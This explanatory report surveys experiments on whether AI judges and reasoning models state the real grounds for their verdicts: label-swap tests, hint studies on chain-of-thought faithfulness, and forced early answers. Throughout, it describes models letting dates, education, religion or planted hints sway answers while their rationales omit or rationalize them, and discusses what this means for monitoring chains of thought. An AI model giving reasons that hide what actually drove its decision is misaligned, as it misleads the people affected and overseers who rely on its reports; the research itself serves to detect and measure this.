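The judges and the students mentioned precedent at almost the same rate, although it had a detectable effect only on the students. The judges wrote less, averaging 93 words to the students' 163, so they mentioned precedent more often relative to the amount they wrote. How often a group cites a reason is evidently a poor measure of how much that reason influenced the group.

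The hundred runs are repeated draws from one model, not a hundred independent judges. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with the same settings, which should have reproduced the output, 24 of the 100 verdicts changed. The summaries may also have removed the subtle details that made Horvat sympathetic. In eight later replications, four other models read the complete file, each under two settings. Four of the replications showed a sympathy effect, though in one of those four the model was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o's lack of a sympathy effect may therefore be partly due to details missing from the summaries it read.

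For the car accident case, Posner and Saran used GPT-5, which could read the whole file at once. It gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions, and sympathy made no difference. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. "Correct" here means what Klerman and Spamann meant by it. In the South Dakota cases, a correct answer therefore shows that the models consistently applied one reading of a flexible standard, and a thoughtful judge might read that standard differently.

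### Why lawful verdicts do not vouch for the reasons

Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear and accurate, and its verdicts were all correct. The experiment supports the conclusion that the facts that decide the case under the law also determine GPT-5's answer, but it does not establish that the reasoning in the opinions produced the verdicts. Like the essay grader, GPT-5 may base its choice directly on the file and not on what it writes. The opinion and the verdict would then agree because both are based on the file, without either affecting the other.

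Changing the file cannot distinguish these possibilities, because any change can affect both the verdict and the opinion. An experimenter would have to keep the file the same and manipulate the reasons.

GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, illustrates how a model can reach legally correct results without applying the law. Posner and Saran report in *Silicon Formalism* that it followed the law in every South Dakota case and in no Wyoming case. They suggest that it favored the law of the state where the parties lived, regardless of local doctrine. Someone who had tested it only on South Dakota cases would have seen a perfect score and might have concluded that it was carefully applying South Dakota's standard. GPT-5 was right in both states, so favoring the law of the parties' home state cannot explain its results. But a test can rule out only habits that would have produced at least one wrong answer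 on it.

In one variation of their experiment, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o for a verdict with no rationale. The results were slightly different but followed the same general pattern, so GPT-4o evidently did not need to write out its reasons to respond to the precedent. This does not carry over to reasoning models or to people. *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) takes up the separate question of whether having to write reasons changes a court judge's ruling.

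In another variation, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide Horvat's appeal according to each of five judicial philosophies, using the version in which the precedent favored affirming. It affirmed every time. It gave a legalistic explanation when told to be a formalist, but when told to be a legal realist, it wrote about the realities of modern warfare and the need to hold supporters of war crimes accountable. Yet when Posner and Saran had asked it to predict how fictional judges with various philosophies would rule on the same appeal, it predicted that two would reverse. GPT-4o changed its reasons to suit the instruction but kept the same verdict, as one would expect if the reasons did not determine the verdict. It may also have assessed the case for affirming as strong enough to succeed under any philosophy.

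When prompted to act as a legal scholar evaluating the trial court, GPT-4o approved the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the reverse of the human judges' leaning. None of its rationales mentioned this sympathy effect. Only this one of the several prompts tried showed an effect (p = 0.012), so the finding could be a fluke, but if the effect is real, reading the rationales would not have revealed it.

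Posner and Saran also told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, since real judges often do. GPT-4o then mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work in its rationales but dismissed it, and his character still had no significant effect on the verdicts. The precedent also stopped having a detectable effect, but 89% of the rationales still cited it.

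## Changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the reasons mention it

Spamann and Klöhn could not tell whether the choice of defendant had changed any one judge's vote, because no judge could decide the same appeal twice with a fresh mind. A language model can decide two versions of a case afresh if each is submitted in a new conversation, so someone testing an AI judge can see which verdicts change.

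The test measures how much verdicts change when only a cue changes (the verdict shift rate) and the share of rationales that mention the cue (the acknowledgement rate). If verdicts shift a lot and the rationales rarely mention the cue, the judge is relying on the cue without stating it.

### Running the test

Suppose a school wants to know whether its AI grader favors essays labeled as the work of an expert writer. The test has six steps.

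1. Choose a cue that the grading criteria make irrelevant. An "expert" label qualifies if the grader should assess only the writing. It is a worse choice for factual answers, because experts are more often right and a judge could defend taking that into account.
2. Hold everything else fixed, including both essays, the instructions and the wording around the label.
3. Label the first essay "expert" and the second "student", get a verdict, then swap the labels and get another.
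4. Repeat both versions with the essays in the opposite order, which makes four prompts per pair. A grader that nearly always picks the first essay leaves few verdicts for a label to change, and only the reordered prompts would reveal this.
5. Submit the unchanged prompts again and count how many verdicts change anyway.
6. Read the rationales and record which ones mention the label.

The fifth step is needed even when developers set a model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero, because verdicts can still change between identical runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four AI judges ten times on identical prompts at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while the least stable judge changed nearly 10%. Changes were concentrated in close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its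 verdicts overall, but about 40% on comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two smaller OpenAI models at temperature zero.

A label is also most likely to change a judgment when the decision is close, so a tester who skips the reruns will blame the label for some changes that would have happened without it.

### Counting the changes

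Say the school tests 200 pairs of essays. Submitting identical prompts a second time changes 24 verdicts, while swapping the labels changes 62. The label therefore accounts for about 38 changes (62 − 24), or 19% of the pairs.

The school then reads the grader's rationales for the 62 changed verdicts and finds that 5 mention the label, an acknowledgement rate of 8%. But about 24 of those verdicts probably changed by chance, so the grader had no influence from the label to report in those cases. If all five mentions belong to the 38 changes that the label caused, the rate is 5/38, or roughly 13%. The acknowledgement rate for those 38 changes is therefore between 8% and 13%, unless the grader mentioned the label more often when the verdict changed by chance.

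Nobody can tell which 38 of the 62 changes the label caused, and with 200 pairs, chance could easily move the 38 by 16 in either direction. Even if the true number were 22, five mentions would be fewer than one in four. The school can conclude that its grader usually leaves the label out of its reasons, but it should not quote the rate to the nearest percentage point.

The direction of the changes is also informative. Suppose 50 of the 62 changed verdicts moved to the essay that had just gained the "expert" label and 12 moved away from it. Random changes should go both ways about equally often, so subtracting 12 from 50 largely cancels them out. This gives 38 again, this time without a rerun. The school could correctly report either that 31% of verdicts changed or that there was a net shift of 19 percentage points towards the label.

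### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B as judges. Each model compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions (from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations on Reddit) and 100 pairs of stories (from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark) in each labeling condition. The labels were invented information about each text, given in a sentence after the pair, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)." They covered the source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), the date (1950 or 2025), and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

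On the factual answers, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30% towards the answer labeled 2025, and none of its rationales mentioned the date. Qwen3 shifted by 32%, but 57% of its rationales mentioned the date. The table gives the results for stories, whose quality has even less to do with these labels. Each cell shows the shift towards the label named first, then the acknowledgement rate.

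| Judge | 2025 or 1950 | Human or language model | Educated or uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16%, 0% | 16%, 0% | 8%, 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9%, 1% | 7%, 0% | 19%, 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31%, 0% | 45%, 1.5% | 35%, 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29%, 5% | 25%, 0% | 74%, 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71%, 0% | 25%, 0% | 65%, 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14%, 0% | 11%, 0% | 46%, 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the starkest result for dates, a 71% shift with no acknowledgement. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with the same design, also found a 16% shift for GPT-4o on dated stories.

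The author's education appeared in 76% of Qwen3's rationales for factual answers but in only 13% of those for stories, even though the education label shifted its story verdicts by 74%. A judge that mentions a cue on one kind of task may therefore omit it on another.

Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift rate in two ways. In the text, it is the proportion of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, like the 31% in the school's test. In the caption to the results for dates, it is the difference in how often the judge picks the first response under the two labelings, like the 19%. The reported results must be differences, as in the caption, because some of the gender shifts are negative and a proportion cannot be. GPT-4o's 30% is therefore a net figure, and more than 30 of its 100 verdicts may have changed.

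Random changes in verdicts tend to cancel out in a net figure, but not perfectly, and Marioriyad and colleagues report no reruns of identical prompts. If 10 of 100 verdicts changed at random, the net shift would usually fall within about 6 points of zero. The shifts for gender ran from −6% to 4%, so they could all be noise, but a shift of 30% or 71% could not plausibly be noise.

They also report no test with the responses in the opposite order. The order stayed the same when the labels changed, so a preference for the first response could not have produced these shifts, but it could have hidden some of a label's effect.

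The acknowledgement rates cover all rationales, not only those for changed verdicts. This makes no difference for GPT-4o on dated answers, since none of its rationales mentioned the date. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales, but it may have done so more or less often when the date decided the verdict. Qwen3 also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, although the ethnicity labels produced a net shift of only −3%, so mentioning a cue is weak evidence that the cue had any influence.

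The prompt also asked the judges to give their chosen response first and "a brief explanation" second, so the explanations could not have affected the choice. The study shows that the judges used cues they did not report, but not what they would have written if they had reasoned first.

### From exam questions to newer models

Researchers first used this method on exam questions, with a hint at one of the answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), added hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the models' chains of thought never mentioned them.

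In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), for example, a model given no hint correctly answered that the Mississippian culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. It switched to "Hohokam" after reading that a Stanford professor favored that answer. In one response, it wrote that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it falsely stated that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and did not mention the professor.

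Chua and Evans took the cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer and had another model check whether the chain of thought described the hint's influence. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model without reasoning training. They also found that models switched answers for unrelated reasons 1% to 5% of the time, and switched to the suggested answer about 10% to 30% of the time.

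*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. Young reports an acknowledgement rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this study. The 39% for DeepSeek-R1 mentioned earlier comes from the same study.

Later work has found higher acknowledgment rates for some models. Young gave 498 questions with similar hints to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size did not predict the rate well. Models acknowledged hints about illicit access to the answers most often (79.4%) and hints that they had given a certain answer before least often (35.5%).

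In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, repeated Chen and colleagues' test on thirty models. Anthropic had written in the documents accompanying its newer models that these models no longer used such hints enough for the test to work. Redwood Research found that every Claude model still followed the hints, though less often than the older ones did. Claude Fable 5 followed incorrect hints more often than any other Claude model in the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among the models that followed incorrect hints most often, and they rarely acknowledged the hints.

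Every model acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones. This may be partly because a model given a correct hint sometimes solves the question without using it. But the gap persisted when Redwood Research removed the questions that a model could get right on another attempt without a hint.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models questions they could already answer correctly, with an incorrect answer planted in the metadata. All eleven chose the planted answer more often than chance. Gemini 3 Flash chose it most often but omitted it from its reasoning at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 chose it moderately often and omitted it the most. A tester therefore needs to measure both rates, because neither predicts the other. OpenAI's and Google's models, and the newest Claude models, show users only a summary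 of their reasoning, so the full reasoning may have included some mentions that the summary left out.

Models followed the planted answer silently much less often when decoding it took work, such as a calculation, and most hardly ever did. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes a similar finding in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). A model that needed its chain of thought to use a clue almost always revealed the clue there. This is encouraging for people who monitor models for complicated misbehavior, but less so for users of AI judges, because the word "expert" can sway a judge without any calculation.

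Dhoot and colleagues also tested versions of one model, OLMo-3, from successive stages of its training. The version trained on example responses followed hints most often, but it frequently worked out the correct answer, wrote that the hint conflicted with it, and said it would follow the hint anyway. The version trained further on which of two responses people or models prefer followed hints less often. When it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present this as its own insight, which looks like conclusion-first reasoning. A finding by Chua and Evans may explain the change. GPT-4o, when rating pairs of responses that gave the same answer, usually preferred the one that did not acknowledge the hint.

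### Deciding what counts as a mention

Much of the spread in DeepSeek-R1's published acknowledgement rates may come from how researchers read the reasoning. Redwood Research had two AI judges read the same transcripts, and Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgements than the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3 Opus's figure was close to the one Chen and colleagues published.

A keyword search counts "the professor says B, but I disagree" as an acknowledgement, while a stricter reader checks whether the text says the hint affected the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* compares three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses, which give overall acknowledgement rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The differences are larger for some hints. For the professor's opinion, Young reports that a method starting with a keyword search found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases,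 and the strict reader found them in 53.9%.

The result also depends on which text the tester reads. Young searched the models' reasoning and their final answers separately for words connected with the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers contained them. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. So a student who receives only a grader's final comments may see no mention of a cue that appears in the grader's chain of thought.

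In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) set out careful rules for testing realistic decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They compare two versions of each application and check whether the reasons mention the changed detail only in cases where the decision also changed. Dismissing the detail as irrelevant counts as a mention, but simply repeating it from the application does not. Their statistical test checks whether more decisions changed in one direction than in the other, so random changes aren't mistaken for bias.

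In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 read two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, mentioning a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

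That 12.4% has the same problem as the school's 8%. The size of the effect and its p-value imply that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against. Many of these changes were probably random, since Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one response to each version. If religion caused only the net difference of about 90, Claude could have cited it in nearly half of the decisions that religion changed. The study is therefore strong evidence that religion affected approvals, but weaker evidence of how often Claude concealed this.

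### Incomplete or rationalized

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that tests with hints fail to distinguish leaving something out from making something up. A model's answer depends on very many calculations, and any readable account has to omit most of them, so an account that omits the hint may still be accurate about everything it includes. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* similarly argues that reporting every step is a very demanding standard, and that it helps to think of a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a narrative.

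Zaman and Srivastava tested the idea on three small models. At least 80% of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer did not mention the hint, which makes them unfaithful by the usual standard. They then generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the probability that, among a given number of responses that followed the hint, at least one would mention it. With 16 responses and a professor's hint, the probability was almost 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. They take the increase as a sign that the models' reports were incomplete.

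The increase is less impressive than it looks. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its responses to every question, at least one of 16 responses would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the worry that their measure picks out favorable responses. They answer that mentions of hints in metadata or visual markers barely increased in these models, so the measure does not rise automatically. But a student receives only one rationale, so the chance that a single response mentions the hint matters more.

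Lack of space doesn't explain the missing acknowledgements very well either. Young found no consistent relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and how often it acknowledged hints. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote about four times as much as GPT-OSS-120B but acknowledged hints 57% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-OSS-120B. Chua and Evans told models without reasoning training to include all relevant factors, but this did not significantly increase acknowledgements. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, the request for a brief explanation may have discouraged models from mentioning the changed detail, but Qwen3 still mentioned ethnicity in almost half of its rationales for factual answers, where ethnicity barely mattered.

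Zaman and Srivastava make a better argument with a second experiment. They removed the professor's hint from the question but gave the model the reasoning it had written after seeing the hint. This reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three models, even though it did not mention the professor. The hint had therefore affected the answer partly by changing the reasoning, so the models were not simply choosing an answer and then writing reasons for it. When the hint was in the metadata, most of its effect generally did not come through the reasoning, which fits rationalization better.

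The experiment did not identify silent reasoning reliably, because the AI judge that looked for mentions had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Most of what it flagged was wrong, and it missed most real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

An AI grader could be influenced in the same way. An "expert" label might make it read an essay more generously and write that the argument is clear, and it might then choose the essay because of that sentence. Swapping the labels cannot show whether this happened or whether the grader immediately chose the expert's essay and then looked for something to praise.

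The judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested gave their verdicts first, so their written reasons could not have influenced those verdicts. The reasons may still be incomplete rather than invented. A judge might assess two stories properly, find them almost equal, and let the date decide. Its praise for the winner would then fairly describe most of what it considered. This could plausibly explain a few changed verdicts among close pairs, but not Claude 3 Haiku's 71% shift, unless most of the pairs were nearly tied.

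The omission is serious in either case for someone deciding whether to appeal. When the verdict changed, the judge had compared the same two texts both times, so their merits alone cannot explain why the winner changed.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a more direct check. It measures how strongly an authority's opinion affected the model internally, by altering the model's activations, and compares this with whether the chain of thought mentions the opinion. The correlation was almost zero (0.006), but the sample was only 32 chains of thought, selected partly for showing a strong effect, so the result does not settle whether models are more likely to mention an opinion when it influences them more.

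## Asking for the verdict before the reasoning is finished

Swapping an "expert" label can show that the label changed a verdict, but not when. Forced answering gives evidence about the timing. The tester cuts the reasoning short, makes the judge give a verdict immediately, and compares it with the verdict the judge gave after reasoning in full.

### Cutting the reasoning short

To test the essay grader, the school first lets it reason in full about each pair of essays and records the winner. The school then goes back to the same reasoning, keeps only the first quarter, adds a marker that ends the reasoning, and starts the answer with words such as "The better essay is". The grader has to complete the sentence. The school repeats this with none of the reasoning, with half and with three quarters. Suppose it does so for 200 pairs and gets these results:

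| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced verdicts that match the final verdict | 70% | 82% | 90% | 96% | 100% |

On a graph, these figures form a rising curve, and the area above it summarizes how much the verdicts depended on later reasoning. The mismatches are 30%, 18%, 10%, 4% and 0%. Averaging each neighboring pair gives 24%, 14%, 7% and 2%, and the mean of those is 11.75%, so the area is about 0.12. A grader that had settled every verdict before writing its first word would score 0.

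If a grader had no idea which of two essays would win until its last word, its early guesses would still match its final verdicts about 50% of the time. A 70% match at the start could therefore come from a grader that had settled only 40% of its verdicts and guessed the rest (40 plus half of 60). Some verdicts would also change on a second full run, so the school should rerun the grader here too before attributing all the mismatches to the reasoning.

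The test goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which called it early answering. The researchers gave a large language model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collected 100 chains of thought per question, and cut each chain off after every sentence to ask for an answer. The area over the curve ranged from 0.02 on easy grade-school science to 0.44 on algebra word problems. Reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers on the three science sets and more than 60% on the algebra. The algebra problems have five options, so a guess is less likely to match the final answer, and the 0.44 can't be compared directly with the school's 0.12.

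Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Models of a given size also changed their answers less often on easier addition problems. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore just be able to do the task without the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues could not independently check how the model reached its answers, so they presented the test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof that reasoning is faithful.

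The tester has to force the early verdict, because a model told to skip the reasoning may still reason first. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to give only a final answer. On two sets of math questions, 43% of the answers still ran past 16 tokens (words or fragments of words), and about two-thirds of those long answers contained a step of reasoning. The researchers then wrote the start of the answer for each model and cut the answer off after 16 tokens.

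The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition math, a chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the answers it gave on request, and by 16.0 points over its forced answers. A tester who had only asked for a quick verdict would have compared two answers that both came after reasoning, seen few changes, and wrongly concluded that the model had committed to its answer early. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off, so a tester has to start the model's answer for it or settle for asking.

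### Corrections and new errors

In the school's test, 60 pairs (30%) got a different verdict with full reasoning than with no reasoning. If experienced teachers have already agreed on the better essay in every pair, the school can split the 60 into corrections, where the grader switched to the better essay, and new errors, where it switched to the worse one. With 45 corrections and 15 new errors, reasoning would have raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. With 30 of each, accuracy would have stayed the same.

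Lanham and colleagues' logic questions look like the second case. Their model was right 42% of the time without reasoning and 43% with it, but the area over the curve was 0.26, the second highest of the eight question sets. Similar accuracy with and without reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored its reasoning. On a set that asked for the best ending to a passage, reasoning lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%, so it changed some answers.

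Forecasting is closer to grading than algebra is, since it also calls for judgment. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forced answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. On questions with more than two possible answers, some of the changes between forced and reasoned answers will also be from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

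In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen3 models as judges with their reasoning mode on and off. When comparing answers to reasoning problems, the largest model was right 77.1% of the time without reasoning and 96.1% with it. Reasoning therefore corrected its verdict on between 19.0% and 22.9% of comparisons and introduced an error on at most 3.9%.

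On difficult chat comparisons, the same judge's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8%, almost the same gain. This could reflect anything from 19% corrections and no new errors to 40% corrections and 21% new errors. Someone relying on this judge would want to know the actual split, which can't be worked out from the accuracy figures.

Comparing only the first and last verdicts also misses changes in between. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made models that reason about images give an answer after every step. On 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open-ended ones, the models had the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one.

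Some of those right answers were probably luck, because a model that keeps changing its answer over thirty steps has many chances to reach the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple choice, where the rate was lower. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that models given only the first quarter of their reasoning kept nearly half of their correct solutions, and also correctly answered some questions they had got wrong after reasoning in full.

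### Recall questions and hard science

Forced answers can also show whether a model's text keeps up with what the model is about to answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions. At successive points in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

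- They forced an answer, by ending the reasoning, opening the answer field and comparing the probabilities of the four letters.
- They used a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations.
- They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and say which option the writer seemed to be heading for, without solving the question itself. It could also reply that the text gave no clear sign.

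On the recall questions, the forced answers and the probe were accurate from the start, while the reader of the text matched their accuracy only later. On the science questions, all three started out much less accurate and improved at similar rates.

Boppana and colleagues measured the contrast by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the probe and the text reader differed by 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. When forced answers replaced the probe, the differences were 0.505 and 0.010. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, where the slopes of the probe and the text reader differed by 0.435 on recall questions and 0.227 on science questions.

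These are differences in slope, so 0.417 does not mean that the probe was 41.7 points more accurate. A figure near zero means that the text and the model's internal state moved together, though the text could still have been a constant distance behind. Gemini was also instructed to hold back when in doubt, which probably made the text look less revealing than it was. But the instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they don't easily explain why the sets differ so much.

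One recall question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall it and went through all four options three times, while the probe predicted the same answer with high confidence throughout. Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 at first favored the answer that fits Python 2, then noticed the difference between the versions at step 38, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to a new answer.

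Boppana and colleagues also looked at the steps where a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realization. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and realization made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% of the steps in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. Backtracking is therefore associated with real uncertainty and is not merely a show of doubt for the reader.

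These turns are still a weak signal in any one response. At those rates, 100 steps would contain two of them when DeepSeek-R1 is confident and four or five when it is uncertain. Their timing was also inconsistent. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often just after a shift in the probe's reading, but this did not hold on the science questions. In GPT-OSS, the turns seemed to come before the shifts, and the patterns changed considerably with how many steps ahead the researchers looked.

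### When the answer last changes

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence and noted when it last changed. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

The 32% is an average over very different tasks. The answer changed at some point in about 77% of math problems with numeric answers, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 1% of queries that asked the model to select a software tool. Datta and colleagues counted a new answer only once it had lasted for several steps. Without that rule, the multiple-choice figure would be 41%. Choosing between two essays is more like selecting a tool than solving a math problem, so graders might also settle early, but Datta and colleagues did not test grading.

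The paper's title claims more than its measurements support. A tester can identify the last change in the answer only after the chain of thought is complete. If the model uses 760 tokens to check its answer and finds nothing wrong, the record looks the same as if those tokens were padding. Supreme Court votes that don't change between conference and decision present the same problem.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked confidence as well as answers. They made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence most, which they call the commitment boundary. When GPT-OSS-20B solved math problems, the biggest rise was typically 4.6 times the second biggest, so the model usually reached its answer in one jump. Google's Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning,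 and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%, depending on the set of questions.

Scalena and colleagues dropped all cases in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning or in which reasoning raised its confidence only modestly. Their results therefore cover only questions on which reasoning mattered, and don't show how often a model starts with its answer settled. Removing the easiest questions may also explain why they found that the boundary depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, while Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty.

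They then altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition math. When they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps are "epiphenomenal", meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it.

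The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers deleted everything after the boundary when they altered the early numbers, but kept the early work intact when they altered the later ones. The model had correct work to recover from only in the second case. The later text also had some effect on the answers, since more than a quarter of them changed when the researchers altered half of the later numbers.

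### Forced verdicts from AI judges

People who test AI judges often use the shortest version of forced answering, in which they check whether "A" or "B" is more probable as the judge's first token and never let it write anything. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examines how this affects measurements of position bias. Five small judges compared pairs of answers in both orders, with any reasoning mode off and an instruction to reply with exactly one character.

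Two of the judges nearly always began with a verdict. The other three, all Qwen3 models, would have begun with something else on 12% to 49% of the pairs in a benchmark of technical questions. A tester who compares only the probabilities of "A" and "B" still gets a winner on those pairs, even though the judge had not chosen one.

Across 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the answers reversed 89.7% of the forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% when the judges wrote out a response first. In a reversal, the judge chose the same position both times, so a different answer won. In 827 of the 829 reversals of forced verdicts, the judge chose the first position.

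A judge that chose at random would reverse itself on half the pairs, which is close to the 47.5% observed. Villuri and colleagues also found accuracy near chance on these pairs with either method, so the judges could barely tell which answer was better, even after writing. Forcing a verdict made this inability look like a strong preference for the first answer. It changed overall accuracy by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so someone checking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

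The same thing could distort the left-hand end of the school's curve. Suppose the grader always picks the first essay when forced to give a verdict with no reasoning, and picks the first essay in 70% of its final verdicts. The forced and final verdicts would then match 70% of the time at the 0% point, as in the table, even though the forced verdicts contain no information about the essays.

The school can force an early verdict with the essays in each order. If the same essay wins both times, the grader already favored it. If the same position wins both times, the school can then check the final verdicts in both orders. If the position preference disappears after the grader reasons, forcing the early verdict may have caused it, but if it persists, the grader's actual verdicts are biased by position.

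A first token that names a winner is usually the judge's conclusion, but not always. Qwen3-4B opened with one letter and then reasoned to the other in 15 of 271 cases (5.5%), despite the instruction to write a single character. The rates for the other three judges that Villuri and colleagues checked ranged from 0% to 5.4%. The answer labels also affect how often a judge begins with a verdict. Qwen3-8B did so on 51% of pairs when the researchers labeled the answers "X" and "Y", and on 68% when they used "1" and "2".

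Reading the probabilities after the reasoning has the opposite problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that a judge that reasons first has already committed to a verdict in its prose, and the verdict field merely copies it. Near-certainty at that point doesn't show when the judge decided. The right-hand end of the school's curve is high partly because the text may already name the winner by then.

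### Predictable verdicts and fixed ones

A verdict is predictable if someone can tell early on what it will be. It is fixed if different reasoning would not have changed it. Suppose the grader leans towards the first essay at once, then checks its quotations, and would switch if they were invented. If all the quotations in the test are genuine, the forced verdicts will always match the final ones, even though the checks could have changed the result.

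So when a forced verdict with no reasoning matches the final verdict in both orders, the school can conclude that the grader didn't need its written reasons to reach that verdict, but not that it would have ignored them. On the anachronism questions from earlier, misleading reasoning changed most of the models' answers. In the same study, Cox and colleagues changed models' answers by steering their activations along the direction that predicted the answer, which is evidence that the early signal influences the outcome as well as predicting it.

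Before the commitment boundary, GPT-OSS-20B often settled for a while on an answer that it later dropped. It gave these temporary answers an average probability of 0.69, so a tester who stopped the model at that point would have recorded one as a fairly confident commitment.

Probes raise a similar doubt because they can detect an answer that the model would not yet give. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a probe's reading with the answer the model gives when forced, and checking whether that answer persists at later points. In its experiments, the forced answer changed substantially during the reasoning and usually became stably correct only near the end.

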